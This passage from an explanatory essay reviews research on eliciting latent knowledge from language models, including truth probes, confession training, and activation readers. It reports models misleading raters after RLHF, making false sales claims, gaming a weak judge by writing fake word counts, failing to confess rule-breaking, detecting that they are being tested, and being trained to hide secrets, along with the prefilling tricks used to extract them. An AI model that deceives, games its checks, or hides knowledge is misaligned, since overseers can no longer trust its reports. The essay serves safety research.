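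An example in Andreas's paper fits either view. In the prompt, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, then explained why this is wrong. The model could have produced both the mistaken belief and the correct physics because it represents the truth separately, or because it was simulating a narrator who knows physics.

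The two views imply different results for a probe trained on text from reliable speakers and then tested on a mistaken one. If the model has a single representation of truth, the probe should still give correct answers, and so disagree with the model's output. If the model represents only the beliefs of characters, the probe should give the mistaken speaker's answers or stop working. The model might also combine the two, working out the facts in its earlier layers and adjusting them for the speaker in its later ones.

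### Searching for truth without labels

The best-known attempt to find such a representation is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. It uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and it needs no correct answers:

1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two statements, *x⁺*, which answers "Yes", and *x⁻*, which answers "No".
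2. Run both through the language model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for the "No" statements, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last.
4. Train a probe that gives each statement a probability *p* of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

*loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²*

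The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, the probe could achieve this by always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so the method doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy in their tests.

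CCS was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained with correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, which is why Burns and colleagues suggested that models may have a general representation of truth.

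They also tried to mislead the models by starting each prompt with incorrectly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The difference may not show that CCS can find what a model knows regardless of whom it is imitating, because correct answers in the same position had a similar effect on the model's behaviour. UnifiedQA's accuracy may have dropped because the format was unfamiliar, rather than because it was imitating someone who gets things wrong.

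### What consistency can't distinguish

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that properties other than truth can also satisfy the CCS loss. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, both terms of the loss are zero if the probe outputs *p(x⁺)* = 1 and *p(x⁻)* = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a simple probe can compute the property from a model's activations. The probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent.

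In one experiment on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, each prompt contained a film review and ended with a distracting word, either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. With this word added, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes identified the random word every time. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes this weakness to CCS's assumption that, once the difference between "Yes" and "No" has been removed, the most prominent remaining difference is between true and false answers.

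The experiments with opinions matter more for ELK. Farquhar and colleagues added a sentence saying that Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, thinks the review is positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice sorts texts by topic correctly, except that she mislabels texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced her wrong labels for companies while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

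Adding more consistency requirements may not help. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, because this helps to predict what they write. If those beliefs are consistent, they will meet the same requirements as the truth. Burns had suggested that few features would meet them, so researchers could list those features and pick out the model's own knowledge, but Farquhar and colleagues think there could be a great many.

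Their experiments are better evidence against CCS than for the simulator view. They acknowledge that their probes may not have found Alice's beliefs. When the prompt states her opinion, a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matches the word at the end. A probe trained with correct labels worked well in all their experiments, so the right answer was still in the activations when the unsupervised methods found something else.

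### Models that err for one speaker

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) tested the rival predictions more directly. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, but makes a systematic error if "Bob" appears. For example, when checking addition with "Bob" in the prompt, it accepts a sum only if the first digit is one too high.

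The researchers trained linear probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested them on prompts with Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The best method closed 89% of the AUROC gap between Bob's untruthful answers and Alice's truthful ones. In a harder test, they trained the probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest. Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average and Alice's 0.87, while the best probe scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap.

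So the models still represented the correct answer when their output was wrong, as the shared-truth view predicts. This was clearest in the middle layers. Probes on later layers sometimes matched the wrong output instead, as expected if the network adjusts the facts for the speaker in its later layers. Anyone using such a probe would therefore have to choose the layer carefully.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This removes much of its intended advantage, which was that it needs no labels and so could learn from questions nobody can answer. On one model, Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts also reduced the share CCS recovered from 67% to roughly zero, while the share recovered by a probe trained with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

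The probe in Mallen and colleagues' main result may be reporting what Alice would say rather than what is true. Alice is always right, so both kinds of probe would give identical answers, and the network may be computing Alice's answer even when Bob is speaking. To separate the two, researchers could give Alice a systematic error of her own and a third speaker the correct answers, then check whose answers the probe matches when Bob speaks. Fine-tuning also taught these models to answer correctly for Alice, whereas nobody trains an ordinary base model to keep one speaker truthful. Still, the probes recovered more of the gap in more capable models, which is encouraging.

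### When does a representation count as a belief?

A probe that gives the right answers may still have found something other than a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for belief, each of which a representation can meet to some degree. The table applies them to the opinions of a character who is sometimes wrong.

| Requirement | What it asks | Would a character's opinions meet it? |
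|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Are the readings mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer? | Only where the character is right |
| Coherence | Do they fit together across negations, rephrasings and combinations of statements? | Yes, if the character is consistent |
| Uniformity | Does the same way of reading them work across subjects? | Possibly |
| Use | Does the model rely on them in producing its output? | Yes, when that character is speaking |

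Accuracy best distinguishes the character from the truth, but researchers can test it only on settled questions. On those questions, many other properties coincide with truth, including Herrmann and Levinstein's examples "true and easily verifiable online" and "true and believed by most Westerners". These properties are similar to the human simulator, and they would differ from the truth on exactly the questions that ELK is about.

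Existing probes have failed simpler tests. In earlier work, Levinstein and Herrmann took probes that other researchers had trained to recognise true statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negations to the statements, which originally had none, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true from false differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, and note that better ways of reading activations could lead to a different conclusion.

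Use is hard to test for a different reason. If researchers edit a model's record of a noun from plural to singular, they know that "are" should become "is". They don't know what should happen when they edit a belief, because an honest speaker and a liar both depend on knowing the truth but use it in opposite ways. In a quirky model, editing the correct sum might change Alice's answer but not Bob's. A convincing test would therefore have to make the same edit under several speakers and check that each responds appropriately.

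Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that finding a concept in a model's activations isn't enough to show what the model believes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "the diamond has gone". A system can believe a proposition, give it a probability, have it as a goal, or suppose it for the sake of argument. A probe that responds to "the diamond has gone" might be detecting any of these attitudes. In a text predictor, it might also be detecting a belief about what somebody else thinks, such as that the guard thinks the diamond has gone.

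Chalmers also distinguishes active beliefs from those a system could bring to mind. In a neural network, he suggests, activations would encode the active beliefs and weights would encode the rest. Probes read activations, so they can find only active beliefs. Burns and colleagues acknowledge the same limit, since CCS needs a model that can judge whether a statement is true and is actually doing so. A model might have enough knowledge in its weights to recognise a theft and still not consider the possibility while predicting the guard's next entry.

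Chalmers's long-term goal is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a base model, the log would also need to record whose attitudes they are. He allows for attitudes of a more general kind that don't require a mind, and ELK needs only these. A thermostat, for example, represents the current temperature and aims at another.

### Can a base model know what no author knew?

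A base model could learn more than the writers of its training text believed. If it couldn't, it would contain little latent knowledge worth eliciting. The guard notes two events in his log without connecting them, but a model that has read about many other thefts can connect them. Facts can also be spread across many documents, with no single writer knowing all of them. And some text is close to a camera recording. The readings in a weather station's log depend on the weather, whatever the person who publishes them believes.

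The Othello and belief-state experiments are indirect evidence that networks make this sort of inference. But in those experiments, as in every experiment with CCS and quirky models, the researchers already knew the answers, which they needed to grade the probes.

Researchers could test for knowledge that no author had by training a model only on text from before a certain date, then probing it for facts discovered later. If a probe did better than both the experts of the time and the model's own written answers, this would be good evidence that the model knew something no author did. The researchers would have to keep later text out of the training data and choose discoveries that the earlier text contained enough evidence to support.

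Training on text would still give a model no reason to represent some facts. One example, from Herrmann and Levinstein, is whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, since no sentence anyone has written depends on the answer. The same is true of a theft that nobody ever detects, because every later entry in the log will read as if it hadn't happened. A model could learn to suspect such thefts only from cases in which somebody eventually discovered the theft.

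## Is training a chat assistant the same as training a reporter?

Developers turn a base model into an assistant using something close to ARC's baseline strategy. They take a network that has learned to predict, gather questions with answers that people have written or rated, and fine-tune the network on them. In this analogy, the base model is the predictor, the answers are the labels, and fine-tuning trains the reporter.

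The procedures differ in where the reporter is. In the vault, the predictor has weights *θ* and produces an internal summary of the situation, *z*. The reporter reads that summary using some weights of its own, *φ*:

*z = f(situation; θ)*
*answer = r(question, z; φ)*

An assistant has no separate reporter parameters *φ*. Training changes the base model's weights to *θ′*, which produce answers that people rate more highly. The same weights hold the knowledge and produce the report, so training the report can alter the knowledge. ARC's general problem statement limits this by requiring the model to stay about as good at its original task. An assistant's developers have less reason to require this, because users want answers rather than continuations of web pages.

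*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment showing that fine-tuning can change a model's predictions too. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user tosses a coin to choose the model's next task. Heads means a dice problem, tails means helping to poison a city's water supply, and the message breaks off just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Because the unfinished message was the user's, the model was only predicting what came next. Its base model typically gave about even odds across many versions of the test.

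So a forecast had moved towards the outcome the assistant would prefer. A forecast of a coin toss is easy to distort, because the model has no evidence about the result. The experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning distorts better-informed predictions. But the vault's predictor was supposed to have no preference between outcomes.

Developers also want more from an assistant than accurate reports. According to OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), the reward for an answer combines correctness, style, helpfulness, safety and other considerations, and rewarding a model too strongly for pleasing people can make it overly agreeable. Some of these aims require the assistant to withhold what it knows, such as how to make a weapon. An assistant that carries out tasks also has to report on its own work.

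### A ready-made model of the rater

Christiano and colleagues thought that a reporter trained together with its predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people, but they focused instead on a reporter that builds its own. They thought this was the harder problem, because a reporter prevented from reusing the predictor's model could still build one, and doing so might be simpler than translating honestly. So they thought researchers should avoid methods that work only against reuse. The case they chose was also easier to explain, and it could arise even if the predictor had no model of people.

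This reasoning is convincing when honest translation is very complicated, but less so when it is only moderately complicated. Suppose that training picks the simplest reporter that fits the labels. Building a model of human judgment costs 100 units of complexity, and connecting to an existing one costs 5. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Cost of honest translation | If the simulator must build its own model of people | If it can borrow the predictor's |
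|---|---|---|
| 2 | Honest reporter wins | Honest reporter wins |
| 50 | Honest reporter wins | Simulator wins |
| 500 | Simulator wins | Simulator wins |

ARC's counterexample is the row with translation at 500, where banning borrowing achieves nothing. With translation at 50, the ban determines whether training produces an honest reporter or a simulator. ARC thought that language models might mostly share people's concepts, which would keep translation fairly easy. Methods that ARC had good reason to ignore while looking for a worst-case solution might therefore help with today's assistants. Nobody has measured these quantities in a real model, so we don't know which row describes today's assistants.

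Christiano and colleagues also doubted that an honest reporter would be easier to train if the predictor already modelled people. Both reporters account equally well for how people answer questions, so any advantage for the honest one has to come from the rest of the predictor.

### What approval rewards

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users to win their approval. It resembles human simulation, but the two can give different answers. ARC's human simulator gives the conclusion a person would reach from the evidence, while a sycophantic assistant repeats the user's stated opinion. If a programmer writes "I think I've fixed the bug", a sycophant agrees, but a simulator of a competent engineer would still point out any bug the engineer would find.

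Developers can test for sycophancy by asking questions they know the answers to and varying the opinion the user expresses. This test can't detect human simulation, because a model that simulates the developers is wrong only where the developers are wrong too. Training with better-informed raters could therefore remove an assistant's sycophancy even if the assistant is still a human simulator.

The usual way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns to imitate people's ratings and the language model then learns to score well with it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. One small model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge each answer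 and ten minutes to judge each program. RLHF raised human approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the story task, people accepted 65.1% of wrong answers after RLHF, up from 41.0% before.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the story task. The training code cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the story at all. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly and could improve its score only by sounding convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the study with human judges, and they corrected only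 one version of the task. They also accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The original researchers told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators have limited information too.

The story task is also weak evidence about ELK because a model that hasn't read the story has no hidden knowledge of the answer. A closer test would give the model the whole story and hide most of it from the judge, but neither team trained a model this way. Wen and colleagues did test a probe that had been almost perfect at detecting flaws other researchers had deliberately trained into a model. It did no better than chance at detecting the RLHF-trained models' errors. The models may not have known they were wrong, or the probe may have measured the wrong thing.

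Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, did give the assistant information that the user lacked. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to the truth. In simulated shopping conversations, a user wants a product with a particular feature. The assistant sees a table of the products' features, but the user sees only their prices. The researchers varied what the table said about the cheapest product, then had another language model classify what the assistant claimed. The results below are for Llama-3-8b.

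| What the table says about the feature | Assistant claims the product has it, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The bottom row is closest to ELK, because there the assistant had the correct information and the user could not check it. When the table had no information about the feature, the assistant was bluffing and had no knowledge to hide.

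To find out whether the model still had the facts right, Liang and colleagues also asked it a multiple-choice question and treated the probability of its first token as its belief, *p*. They compared this with its claim in the conversation, *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", using

*Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between p and y|*

An index of 0 means that claims depend entirely on beliefs, and 1 means that the two are unrelated. A consistent liar scores 0, just as an honest speaker does, because both base their claims on what they believe. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, not much more confused about them.

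This is direct evidence that approval training can widen the gap between a model's estimate and its stated answer. But the "belief" was measured by asking the same model in a different format, so it may not be everything the model knows. The tested models were also small, and their RLHF rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The effect was much weaker outside the shopping task. RLHF increased four kinds of misleading language, such as vague qualifiers and true statements chosen to mislead, by 27–58% in the shopping conversations, but only by about 8–10% in a more varied set of 2,400 scenarios.

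### A separate reward for honesty

OpenAI's confession training tries to remove the conflict between pleasing people and telling the truth. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its answer. In it, the model lists what the answer was supposed to achieve, assesses whether it did, and describes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. This restores part of an advantage that the vault's predictor had, since an honest report no longer lowers the model's reward during training.

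In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI describes this as the probability of both happening, so it seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The share of misbehaviour that the model failed to admit would then be about 9% if it misbehaved half the time, and 44% if it misbehaved a tenth of the time.

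*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. Training made little difference when nothing had gone wrong, but it made a model that had misbehaved much more likely to admit that it had failed an objective, instead of expressing uncertainty about whether it had. Confessions seemed to get worse in one test, where the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of these apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to stay below the limit.

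OpenAI also tried using one weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with a specified number of words, which the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after each sentence, whatever its real length, and the judge became worse at spotting failures. But the confessions, scored by the same judge, became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

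Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing two probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission, and *d* the chance that it accepts a false denial. Honesty earns more reward whenever

*a > d*

A judge that can't reliably count words can still check one sentence once the model has pointed out the mistake, so *a* is high. Barak and colleagues give an example in which false confessions fool the judge half the time. Honesty is still the better policy if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

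Suppose someone has replaced the diamond in the vault with a fake, but the footage looks flawless to the judge. A denial fits everything the judge can see, so *d* might be 95%, while an admission without proof might convince the judge only 20% of the time. The reward that produced honest confessions about word counts would then favour denial. Confession training is therefore most promising when the model can point to evidence that the judge understands, which may not exist in ARC's hardest cases.

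A model trained to confess to mistakes that a judge can check might also confess to mistakes the judge can't check. OpenAI tested its model on different kinds of task from those used in training, so the results are evidence that confessing carries over from one kind of task to another. But the researchers had to recognise misbehaviour to score the tests, so the results don't show whether confessing carries over to misbehaviour that nobody can recognise. The earlier experiments on quirky models, in which probes trained on easy questions also worked on hard ones, have the same limit.

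Confessions also meet only part of ELK's goal. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion, including cases where the model hadn't detected its mistake. Barak and colleagues add that a model might answer questions honestly but never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about.

### Choosing an honest character

Honesty might carry over from checkable questions to uncheckable ones if training changes what kind of speaker the assistant is. According to the persona selection model, further training selects one of the characters a base model can simulate and refines it into the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what this character is like.

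Marks and colleagues use the idea to explain why models trained to insert security flaws into code may also express a wish to harm people. Someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in other ways. When the training prompts ask for insecure code, training on the same outputs doesn't have this broad effect, because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of malice.

The account makes a similar prediction about honesty. Suppose a company wants its assistant to keep its instructions secret. The assistant could claim not to know them, or it could say it isn't allowed to share them. Both answers keep the secret, but rewarding the lie should produce a character that is more willing to lie about other things. Similarly, rewarding the assistant for admitting errors on easy questions should favour a character that is honest on hard ones. Rewarding false sales claims, as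 in the shopping experiment, might do more damage than one would expect from the number of false claims.

But an honest character reports what the character believes, and the network may have information that the character lacks, as with the night guard and the model predicting his log. An assistant based on honest, well-informed people might give the answer those people would give in good faith. It would then answer as a human simulator does, even though the character never lies.

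Marks and colleagues describe another way this could happen. Suppose developers train a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a liar, or it could normally simulate someone whose knowledge runs to 2025 and switch to someone whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the assistant withholds what the network knows, but neither simulated character is dishonest, so a method that looks for signs of lying might find nothing.

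Marks and colleagues are unsure how fully the persona selection model explains assistants. They cite studies that found some internal features only in models trained as assistants, though in one study these were under 1% of the features. They also expect that much more of this training could give models goals that don't belong to any character.

### Knowledge the model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, introduces a way to find the part of a model's internal information that the model could put into words. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the activations would affect the final layer, either at the same token or at any later one. They average the result over 1,000 prompts:

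*J = average of ∂h(final layer) / ∂h(this layer)*

where *h* stands for the activations. They then multiply a layer's activations by *J* and apply the model's usual last step, which converts activations into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of the words that those activations tend to make the model say, now or later.

The lists often contained concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the next word of the answer. For example, they showed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in code it was reading and instructions planted in search results. In some safety tests, they included words such as "fake" and "fictional", apparently because the model had detected that it was being tested. This is promising for ELK because the method needs only the model and some ordinary text. It requires no correct answers, so developers could apply it to questions nobody can answer.

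The method may still miss the knowledge that ELK is meant to elicit. Most of the features the network represents lie outside this verbalizable part. When the researchers suppressed that part, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, although it struggled with more complex reasoning. A predictor might process sensor tampering automatically too, and the tampering would then influence its forecasts without entering the verbalizable part. The basic method is also limited to concepts that correspond to a single token.

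Assistant training also changes what the method finds. After training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. The researchers describe this as the verbalizable part acquiring the Assistant's point of view. A word on the list may therefore reflect what the Assistant character would think rather than the network's best estimate of the facts.

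The researchers then used this connection to improve behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and representations of words such as "honest" and "integrity" became active inside it. Removing these representations largely undid the improvement. So training a model's reports can change the internal reasoning that produces its behaviour. If raters are mistaken about which plans are safe, training an assistant to agree with them could also make it less likely to represent the danger in words, where this method could find it.

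## Can a separate reporter be trained on a language model's activations?

Training an assistant changes the model whose knowledge researchers want to elicit. They can avoid this by freezing that model, the target, and training a second model, the reader, to describe the target's activations in words. As in the vault example, one model has the knowledge and another reports it. The target keeps its weights, *θ*, and the reader has its own, *φ*, so training the reader can't alter what the target knows. The target also isn't rewarded for the reader's answers.

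The division between reader and target is incomplete because, in each method described here, the reader starts as a copy of the target. A human simulator could therefore still use the target's model of people.

### Readers trained on known answers

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a reader to answer questions about activations in ordinary language:

1. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, together with a user's message and a reply that follows the instruction.
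2. It also wrote questions and answers about the instruction's effects, such as how the assistant will sound.
3. The target, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, processed the conversation while the researchers recorded activations from layer 15.
4. They inserted these activations into the reader's earliest layer, added a question, and trained the reader to give the written answer.

The loss is

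*loss = −log p(answer | activations, question; φ)*

A reader that receives the activations for the instruction can learn to copy its wording. Pan and colleagues therefore often supplied only the activations for the user's message, which come after the instruction and contain some information about it. In one example, a hidden instruction tells the target to pretend to be Claude Shannon, and the target writes a sentence about a codebreaker that would suit Alan Turing equally well. The reader still correctly answers that the character's most famous discovery is information theory. The reader scored 10.8 percentage points higher at uncovering hidden instructions than GPT-4, which saw both the message and the reply.

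This training set had 16,732 items. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million items. They took 64,000 from LatentQA and added 336,000 yes-or-no questions based on existing labelled datasets, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the remaining 600,000, the reader receives activations from a stretch of text and must predict the words just before or after it. These examples need no human labels, because the text supplies the answer.

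### A description that can rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the questions altogether. Their method uses two copies of the target. A verbaliser, *V*, turns an activation *h* into a short text *z*, and a reconstructor, *R*, has to recover the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

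*loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is sampled from V(h)*

The researchers train the reconstructor by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the verbaliser's text leads to a better reconstruction. They report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it recovers every activation perfectly.

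This loss doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each snippet. After this training, the score was 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs that skipped the training on summaries, the text turned into gibberish while the score went up.

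### How a simulator could pass

In ARC's baseline strategy, training doesn't rule out the human simulator, because it matches the labels as well as an honest reporter does. A reporter trained on a language model's activations can similarly score well without reporting what the model knows.

| Reader | What training compares its output with | How it could score well without reporting the target's knowledge |
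|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | Answers that another language model wrote about a hidden instruction | Recover the instruction and answer as that model would |
| Activation oracle | The same answers, existing labels and the surrounding text | Recover the text and judge it as the labellers would |
| Natural language autoencoder | The activation itself | Describe the input and leave the reconstructor to work out the rest |

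Researchers call the shortcut in the top two rows text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that it makes oracles hard to evaluate, because a reader that reconstructs the text and answers from it can do as well as one that reads the target's thinking. In the vault, this reader would be the human simulator, since it would recover the predicted footage from the predictor's activations and say what a viewer would conclude. Training a reader to predict the surrounding words teaches it to reconstruct text from activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that some oracles trained on millions of such examples ignored the question and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

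An autoencoder is trained without labels, so a labeller's mistake can't directly reward a false claim. But its loss doesn't require the verbaliser to state the target's conclusions. The target computes each activation from its input, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that do this. In the vault, the verbaliser could simply list the planned actions, and the reconstructor could infer that they lead to a theft. The reconstruction would be excellent, but the description would only give the owner the plan they already had. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw descriptions that quoted the input. They limit each description to under 500 tokens and train on longer texts, which prevents the verbaliser from copying the whole input but not from summarising it well.

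### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers train models to withhold knowledge, then test whether such tools can recover it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, fine-tuned 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to play the party game Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word and never says it, even when the user guesses correctly. The word doesn't appear in the training data, so the model has to infer it from examples of hints.

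The researchers compared questioning with two ways of reading activations. The logit lens applies the model's final step to a middle layer to get a list of likely next words. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

| Method | Reads activations? | Right at least once in 10 prompts | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
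| Ask for the word | No | 0% | 0% |
| Ask with prompts designed to trick the model | No | 17.5% | 2.4% |
| Begin the model's answer for it, before play | No | 15% | 2% |
| Begin the model's answer for it, after three turns | No | 70% | 57.5% |
| Have a second model guess from the hints | No | 95% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, one guess | Yes | 35% | 16.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess | Yes | 35% | 12% |
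| Logit lens, five guesses | Yes | 75% | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses | Yes | 55% | 35% |

Reading the model's activations worked much better than asking it for the word, but the two methods that did best when allowed only one guess used only text. The hints reveal the word, so this problem is easier than sensor tampering, where the output looks normal. Cywiński and colleagues doubt that guessing from hints would work on a model that hides an objective.

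Later that year, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, tested three kinds of secret:

- A Taboo model knows a secret word.
- Another model follows a hidden instruction, such as to reply in Polish, and never reveals it. The instruction is in Base64, which writes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols.
- A third gives advice suited to a woman (or, in another version, a man) and denies knowing the user's gender.

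A smaller language model acted as auditor and guessed the secret from each technique's output. The most effective techniques in all three settings used prefilling, in which researchers write the first words of a message, such as "My secret is", and let the model finish it. They also had the model complete the user's side of the conversation. The idea is that secrecy training applies mainly to the assistant character and may not affect what the model writes as somebody else. Logit lenses and sparse autoencoders also helped the auditor, but less.

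Karvonen and colleagues then tried an activation oracle on these models. They told each model to reveal its secret, recorded its activations as it answered without doing so, and asked the oracle a direct question about those activations. The oracle identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. It identified the hidden instruction 59% of the time, against 52%. It matched or beat the best text-only method in two of the three settings. These Taboo scores aren't comparable with those in the table, which used activations from models giving hints. The later models had also been trained on much more unrelated conversation, to keep the secret from standing out artificially in their activations.

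### Did the reader make it up?

Activation readers are closer to an ELK reporter than most interpretability tools are. They give an answer without showing how they reached it, and ELK requires only an answer. But this leaves researchers less to inspect when they doubt the answer. ARC warns that a reporter can make up the structure its evaluators are looking for. This is a particular worry here because language models are well suited to making things up convincingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge a similar risk, that a verbaliser could draw its own inferences and describe something the activation doesn't contain.

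To check that their oracle does more than recover text, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on biographies of 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to answer questions whose answers weren't in the prompt, such as what that person's favourite food was. It was right about 14% of the time for open models, compared with 5% for an untrained reader, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracle therefore recovered some information that wasn't in the prompt. But the fine-tuned open models could answer over 80% of such questions themselves, so the oracle missed much of what they knew, possibly because some of that knowledge stayed in the weights.

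The same experiments give reasons to be cautious about any single answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle often guesses wrongly and doesn't signal uncertainty. The scores of the oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained changed by up to 10% when the researchers reworded a question. One oracle, asked why an assistant had given an answer about electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can build a plausible story around the question it is asked, which is one argument for using autoencoders instead.

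Autoencoders' descriptions also contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many when they checked the descriptions against the input text, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. Claims were more reliable when they were about the general theme rather than specifics, or when they recurred at neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but not consistently enough to test individual claims this way. To check whether the descriptions carried information in a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly relying on what the words mean.

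*How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a 2026 replication on the small model Qwen2.5-7B, casts doubt on how much a good reconstruction proves about the truth of the descriptions. One autoencoder's preparatory training used deliberately false descriptions written by Claude. More than 99% of its claims about the text were false, yet it explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for an autoencoder prepared normally. Reinforcement learning also reduced the normal autoencoder's share of true claims from 21% to 7.6%.

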